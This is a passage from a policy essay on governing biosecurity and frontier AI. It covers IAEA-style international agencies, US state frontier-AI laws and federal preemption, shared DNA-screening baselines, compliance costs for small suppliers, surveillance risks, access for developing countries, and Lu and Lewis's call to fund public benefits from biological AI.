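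Revision also costs money. Hindustan Times says biosecurity software needs constant maintenance, since a tool that passes a test today may fail a year later. Frequent changes also burden the companies that must comply. Annual revision may suit technical thresholds, while the underlying duties can stay fixed for longer.

### National or international reach

The IAEA's design contains useful ideas for a world AI agency. Wasil and colleagues describe its 35-seat board, which gives 13 seats to countries with advanced nuclear technology and the rest to elected members, and they suggest that an AI agency could similarly reserve seats for the leading AI powers. They also stress that the IAEA cannot punish anyone. It refers cases to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action, as Russia did to protect Syria after its chemical attacks.

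Good inspection alone does not sustain an agreement either. Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and inspectors confirmed that it was complying. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored sanctions, after which Iran gradually reduced its compliance.

National and even local laws are quicker, and legislators can write them to fit together later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois, all built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to BLG's *New York Enacts A New AI Transparency Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three let developers meet certain state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards. Congress could instead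 override the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft bill would do so for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Countries need a common minimum of controls where a buyer or developer can go elsewhere, as with DNA orders and open AI models. Ventilation, sewage monitoring and liability for local products protect the country that adopts them even if its neighbours do nothing. Kato and colleagues propose a shared baseline for screening, records and the reporting of suspicious orders, with further requirements that depend on local conditions. Their scheme rates a situation by what people can design, how easily they can get DNA, how strong the oversight is, and how clearly the law assigns responsibility, then links the result to one of four levels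 of response. The ratings rely on judgement, and Kato and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a hypothetical case, so nobody yet knows whether two assessors would reach the same level.

### Large firms, surveillance and poorer countries

Critics of this approach argue that rules favour the companies they are meant to restrain. If compliance costs a DNA supplier $200,000 a year, that is 0.02% of sales for a supplier with revenue of $1 billion and 10% for one with revenue of $2 million. Large firms can also afford to help write the rules. Mehta and Hopkins recommend tax incentives and a public certificate to build up independent screening services that small suppliers could hire. They point to pharmaceutical testing, where strict American standards created an industry of outside laboratories.

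AI regulators can simply exempt small developers from the heavier duties, as California does. This is reasonable as long as only rich companies can train the most capable models, but that becomes less true as training gets cheaper. Exempting small DNA suppliers would be a mistake, because they can fill a dangerous order as easily as large ones. It is better to make screening free or nearly free for them.

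Concerns about surveillance are harder to answer. Nuclear inspectors count material, and most citizens never notice them, but controls on biology and AI depend much more on knowing who people are and what they are working on. Each new layer of control tends to keep more records, and the argument for having several layers can always be used to justify another. Banking shows where this can lead. American financial firms file more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year, and some banks have closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer businesses because checking them costs too much. Laboratories at unfamiliar institutions could be refused service for the same reason.

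Defenders of these controls can point out that SB 53 puts its duties on a few developers, not their users, and that a DNA supplier needs to examine only the small share of customers whose orders raise a flag. Companies can also keep the records themselves and release them to investigators for a stated reason. A later government could easily relax these limits. A law would be harder to stretch if it set an expiry date for records, required agencies to publish how often they used them, and gave refused customers an appeal. Some privacy would still be lost, and legislators should weigh that loss when they decide whether an extra layer is worth having.

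Harris reports that many developing countries did not share Western worries about biological research and sometimes saw controls as a disguised way of denying them technology. The nuclear treaty's unequal terms gave them some reason for suspicion. Biotechnology controls can also exclude them less openly. A foreign supplier may not verify a university it does not know, or an AI company may at first admit only Americans to its programme for biologists. Researchers in 15 African countries told IBBIS, the Geneva biosecurity non-profit, that their DNA suppliers did little or no screening, largely because few of the countries had clear rules. Strict standards written elsewhere could cut those suppliers off before anyone had helped them comply.

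Harris concluded that governments without a technology give up its weapons mainly in return for access to its peaceful uses, and Wasil and colleagues find that both the nuclear and chemical agencies help members with such uses. A screening agreement could likewise offer software, training and a recognised certificate. Hindustan Times suggests that India could run screening upkeep as an affordable service for laboratories across the Global South, as it has done with digital identity and payments. Zakaria and colleagues would let suppliers start with basic checks and recommend pilot projects in poorer countries, though they acknowledge that nobody has tested this graduated approach. It would also leave weak suppliers in the system for some years, but driving them out would not stop their customers from buying from suppliers that ignore the rules.

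### The neglect of public benefit

In *Governance strategies for biological AI*, Lu and Lewis argue that calling a technology dual-use leads governments to focus on preventing the worst outcomes while preserving as many benefits as possible, and to assume that those benefits will arrive without help. Markets often fail to deliver them. Companies have too little incentive to develop treatments for extremely rare diseases or new antibiotics, which doctors try to use sparingly. Even if a government prevented every misuse of biological AI, the resulting tools could still mainly serve profitable patients.

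They propose public money for neglected diseases, projects as ambitious as the Human Genome Project, and training for people who understand both biology and computing. They also want governments to track where AI could bring benefits sooner, and to involve the public when safety and benefit conflict. Their suggestion that governments build and run standard tests for dangerous capabilities would also strengthen control, because regulators would no longer depend on each company's account of its models. Small developers would not have to pay for their own tests.

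Much of this is compatible with the controls above, and Lu and Lewis accept that biosecurity will sometimes require hard choices. Vaccine platforms, untargeted sequencing and cleaner air already serve both aims. But their argument exposes a weakness in how governments usually design controls. An agency that is blamed for misuse but gets no credit for cures has a strong incentive to refuse applications. One remedy is to require the agency to publish its approval times and the number of legitimate applicants it rejects, alongside its count of suspicious cases.

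More investment cannot resolve the trade-off when benefit and danger come from the same data. For example, leaving viral data out of a model's training makes the model safer but less useful for developing antiviral drugs. In their short essay, Lu and Lewis propose letting scientists and the public weigh such trade-offs together, but they do not explain who decides if the two groups disagree. They also do not say how much money should go to benefits and how much to protection.
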